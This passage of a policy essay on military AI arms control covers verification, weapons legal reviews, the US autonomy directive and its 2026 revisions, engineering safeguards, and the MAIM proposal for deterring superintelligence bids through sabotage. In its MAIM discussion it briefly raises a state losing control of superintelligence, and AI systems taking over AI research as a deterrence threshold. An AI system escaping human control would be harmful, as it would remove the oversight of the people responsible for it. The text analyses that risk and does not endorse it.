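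Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on inspections, because many private laboratories do the research, the skills are widespread and most of the work has peaceful uses. The same obstacles apply to military AI, and software is even harder to inspect than a laboratory. They answer that such obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to look for verification tools, but it doesn't show that the tools will work.

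Altmann thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than technology. In past debates, some governments used doubts about verification as an excuse to reject treaties they disliked for other reasons. An official American commission on AI called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but also recommended research to change that. A tested verification tool would make such doubts harder to use as an excuse, and it might also help revive failed talks, as the sensor at the missile factory did.

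Verification may not have to catch every violation. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections put no other secrets at risk, some level of imperfect monitoring is always enough for a deal. The United States signed the INF Treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Some agreements work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the ban on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect.

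Partial verification works best if small violations do little harm and large ones are hard to hide. A navy that secretly built three crewless warships above a limit of 100 would gain little, and one that built 60 extra would probably get caught. Limits on autonomy lack this protection, because a single software update could let 10,000 drones choose their own targets and would be no easier for an outsider to detect than an update to one drone.

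Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what AI they possess. A rule that keeps armed drone boats 20 kilometres from another country's coast applies whatever software the boats run, and the other country can check it with radar. But a state can respond only after a violation. That may be acceptable if one boat crosses the line, but not if hundreds cross it at once to attack a naval base.

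Inspections can also produce false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain. If an organisation checked 2,000 honest attack records a year and 1% failed because of damaged files, it would wrongly suspect states of cheating 20 times. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviets could settle a doubtful neutron reading by opening the canister. But if the record of an attack is damaged and the drone destroyed itself, there may be nothing left to inspect.

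## What can a state do without an agreement?

A state can make its own AI weapons less prone to accidents by testing them realistically, limiting where they go and keeping them away from nuclear launch systems. These steps mostly lower p, the chance that an encounter becomes an incident. They do less to reassure a rival, who usually cannot see them. A state can also try to deter its rivals. A 2025 proposal relies on states threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, but carrying out such a threat could start a war.

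### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, and also applies to weapons it buys. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. For an AI weapon, they also need the engineers' test results, because the answer may depend on how often the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle.

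More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

These reviews do little to prevent war. A drone boat that reliably recognises and sinks naval patrol boats could pass, because a patrol boat is a lawful target in wartime and the lawyers don't have to consider what happens if the drone meets one in peacetime. The protocol also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and a review can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it. Britain published a description of its review procedure in 2016, which at least shows that it has one.

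### How the American directive works

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires much more than a legal review. It bans no type of weapon outright, but some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

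At the first review, officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or request instructions if it can't. At the second review, they check that tests under realistic conditions have covered an enemy's likely countermeasures, that operators can switch the weapon off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

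The phrase about human judgement means that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. *The NDAA*, a commentary on American defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites this explanation from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service.

| Weapon | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks a tank formation an officer has selected | No |
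| A supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewless boat by firing at enemy equipment | No |
| A drone that searches an area and chooses targets to destroy | Yes |
| The same drone, after approval, with substantially different software or targets | Yes, again |

The third row matters most for relations between rivals. The exemption for guns on crewed ships covers only urgent or mass attacks, but the exemption for crewless boats has no such condition. So an American drone boat at a disputed reef could carry a gun that fires automatically at a rival's drones, even if the senior officials had never considered what might follow. An operator must be able to intervene, and the ordinary testing and legal reviews still apply.

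The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This requirement discourages casual waivers, but the need is most likely to seem urgent during a crisis, when a poorly tested weapon is also most dangerous.

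The directive probably makes American weapons safer. It also gives rivals some reassurance because it is public, but they can't see how strictly the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

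Annual reviews make sense for a fast-changing technology, but their effect depends on what the Pentagon changes. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after it appeared, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to use their judgement. Hegseth had already favoured speed in his AI strategy of January 2026, which stated that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues).

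The Pentagon offices that would catch mistakes are short of staff and money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its operational test office by two thirds. A rule requiring realistic tests will have little effect if there aren't enough staff to run them.

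Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the directive's reviews a legal requirement. Weapons would need a way for operators to stop them and would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. Including near misses would give engineers more chances to find a fault before it causes a crisis. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the Senate committee's and the House's bills on 8 December, so the final rules may differ from the June draft.

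Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

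One headquarters could give every service the same recall procedures and training. But the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces, and the published wording does not mention preventing accidents. More drones at sea would also raise n, the number of encounters. A Chinese planner will probably give more weight to the new command than to the directive.

### What has China made public?

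No Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it is legally required to review new weapons, but outsiders know little about how it does so. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China told other governments that weapons should remain under human control. The paper does not name officials who must approve an autonomous weapon or describe the tests such a weapon must pass.

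The clearest evidence that China has an internal procedure is a set of regulations on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022. State media described performance tests, followed by trials under combat-like conditions and then checks in service. These rules cover equipment in general. China may have stricter rules for autonomous weapons, but they cannot reassure the United States while they are secret. China could publish its approval steps, as the United States did in 2012.

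### Engineering measures

Realistic testing is the most useful precaution and one of the hardest to do well. To show with 95% confidence that a drone boat causes an incident in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an incident. A major software update can make earlier results out of date, and no navy could stage that many encounters at sea for each version. Most tests would therefore have to take place in simulation, where the other ship behaves only in ways the programmers anticipated.

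Testing may not reassure a rival, because a well-tested weapon is also more effective. A state could get more diplomatic value from its tests by publishing some of the flaws they reveal. Shoker and colleagues argue that if a published flaw later causes an incident, the owner will be more credible when it claims a malfunction. But an enemy could exploit a published flaw, and a government could disguise a deliberate attack as a known malfunction, so publishing works best for flaws that engineers are about to fix.

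**Limits on area and time** stop a fault from spreading. The usual method is a digital boundary, but a boat can only stay inside one if it can track its position, and rivals often jam satellite navigation. Suppose a boat loses its signal 12 kilometres from the boundary, and the error in its estimated position grows by 2 kilometres an hour. After six hours it could have crossed the boundary without its software detecting it, so the software should turn it back well before then.

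Physical limits are more convincing to a rival than programmed ones. A boat with a range of 100 kilometres cannot attack a port 300 kilometres away, whatever its software does, and foreign engineers can estimate its range from its size. A small fuel tank may therefore reduce a rival's fear more than a sophisticated digital boundary would, though it also makes the boat less useful.

**Recall and self-deactivation** are old ideas. A 1907 Hague convention required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A drone could return to base or shut down if it loses contact, but an enemy who knows this can disable it by jamming its radio, or can try to forge the recall signal. The United States does not fit its deployed nuclear missiles with a way to destroy them in flight, partly for fear that an enemy would find out how to trigger it. For a conventional drone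 on a peacetime patrol, losing the machine is usually better than causing an incident. A navy could use a strict shutdown rule in peacetime and relax it in war, but a rival would then worry about when the rule had been relaxed.

**Separating AI from nuclear launch systems** means leaving no data connection through which a program could issue or alter a launch order. Weapons can also have locks that open only with a code from the national leadership. The United States began installing such locks in the early 1960s. Engineers have to maintain the separation through every upgrade, because a new communications program may contain AI that its buyers did not ask for. The June draft in the Senate would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing the weapon's targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Separation lowers q for nuclear war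 even if the rival never learns of it, but the rival cannot check it. Pledges about nuclear decisions have the same weakness.

### Forces that can wait

If a country's nuclear forces can survive an attack, its leader has more time to decide. In the earlier example, the most capable rival had a 36% chance of destroying all 20 mobile launchers. If the country also keeps two submarines at sea, and the rival has a 10% chance of finding and sinking each, the chance of losing all the launchers and both submarines falls to about 0.4%. A leader who trusts these figures can wait to see whether any missiles land instead of acting within minutes of a warning.

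Making its nuclear forces able to survive a first strike is probably the most valuable step a nuclear-armed state can take alone, since it protects against false alarms of every kind, including those caused by AI. It may still frighten a rival, because weapons that can survive a first strike can often carry one out too. China has built more than 300 missile silos since about 2020. The silos may make its force harder to destroy, but many American officials see them as a threat. A state can reduce this fear somewhat by adding spare communication links, decoys and buried command posts, which give its leaders more time to decide and don't add warheads.

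### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence of a different kind. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The argument has four steps:

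1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals would find out in time, because such a project needs huge data centres and a large staff.
3. They could stop it fairly easily, first through covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres.
4. Each state knows this, so none of them makes the attempt.

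Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by discussing in advance how they would respond at each stage, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects to the second step. Governments would watch chips and electricity, but a company can also advance through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did with limited hardware. Rivals might miss a real bid or see one where none exists. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that spies can also get inside AI companies, so governments would not have to rely on counting chips. That is plausible for the largest projects, but a stolen message may show what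 researchers hope to build without showing how close they are.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on the threshold for sabotage. A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it, and the trigger has to come early enough for sabotage to work. "A bid for dominance" is too vague to serve as a trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a clearer threshold, the point at which AI systems take over AI research from people, and note that deterrence has often worked without exact thresholds. But companies automate research one task at a time, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had crossed that threshold.

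Escalation is the most serious problem with MAIM. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate only if it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate. The supporters' best reply is that rivals will be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not the policy has a name, so they should agree on limits beforehand.

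False alarms could make sabotage dangerous, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a secret bid. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time, but they raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm is then correct only about a quarter of the time. Suppose also that an unhindered bid would succeed and cause the other state a loss of 100. Sabotage halves the bid's chance of success but brings a loss of 10, including the risk of retaliation. After an alarm, sabotage prevents an expected loss of about 12, so a rational government would go ahead even though the alarm is probably false. It would attack an innocent rival about once in 20 years. If one in five of these attacks led to war, that would add 0.01 wars a year, equal to the total rate of deliberate attacks in the example at the start.

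The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. It also failed to end the programme, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking the nuclear programme of a larger opponent, China, before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. These cases suggest that covert sabotage may continue for years without causing a war, but that a state determined to stop a programme may eventually bomb it. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as the United States or China would.

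The policy also depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, but a government that expects sabotage will protect or hide them. NSPM-11 already directs American agencies to help AI companies strengthen the physical and cyber security of their data centres. If the defences work, an attacker has to use more force or strike earlier.

Under MAIM, no agreement limits anyone and each state decides for itself when to attack, although Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. In its present form, it could cause a war. It might prevent one if it persuaded governments not to race for superintelligence at all, but nobody has shown that the threat would be clear and believable enough to do so. Its more useful parts are the talks about thresholds and the inspections that might follow, and governments can pursue both without threatening to bomb a data centre.
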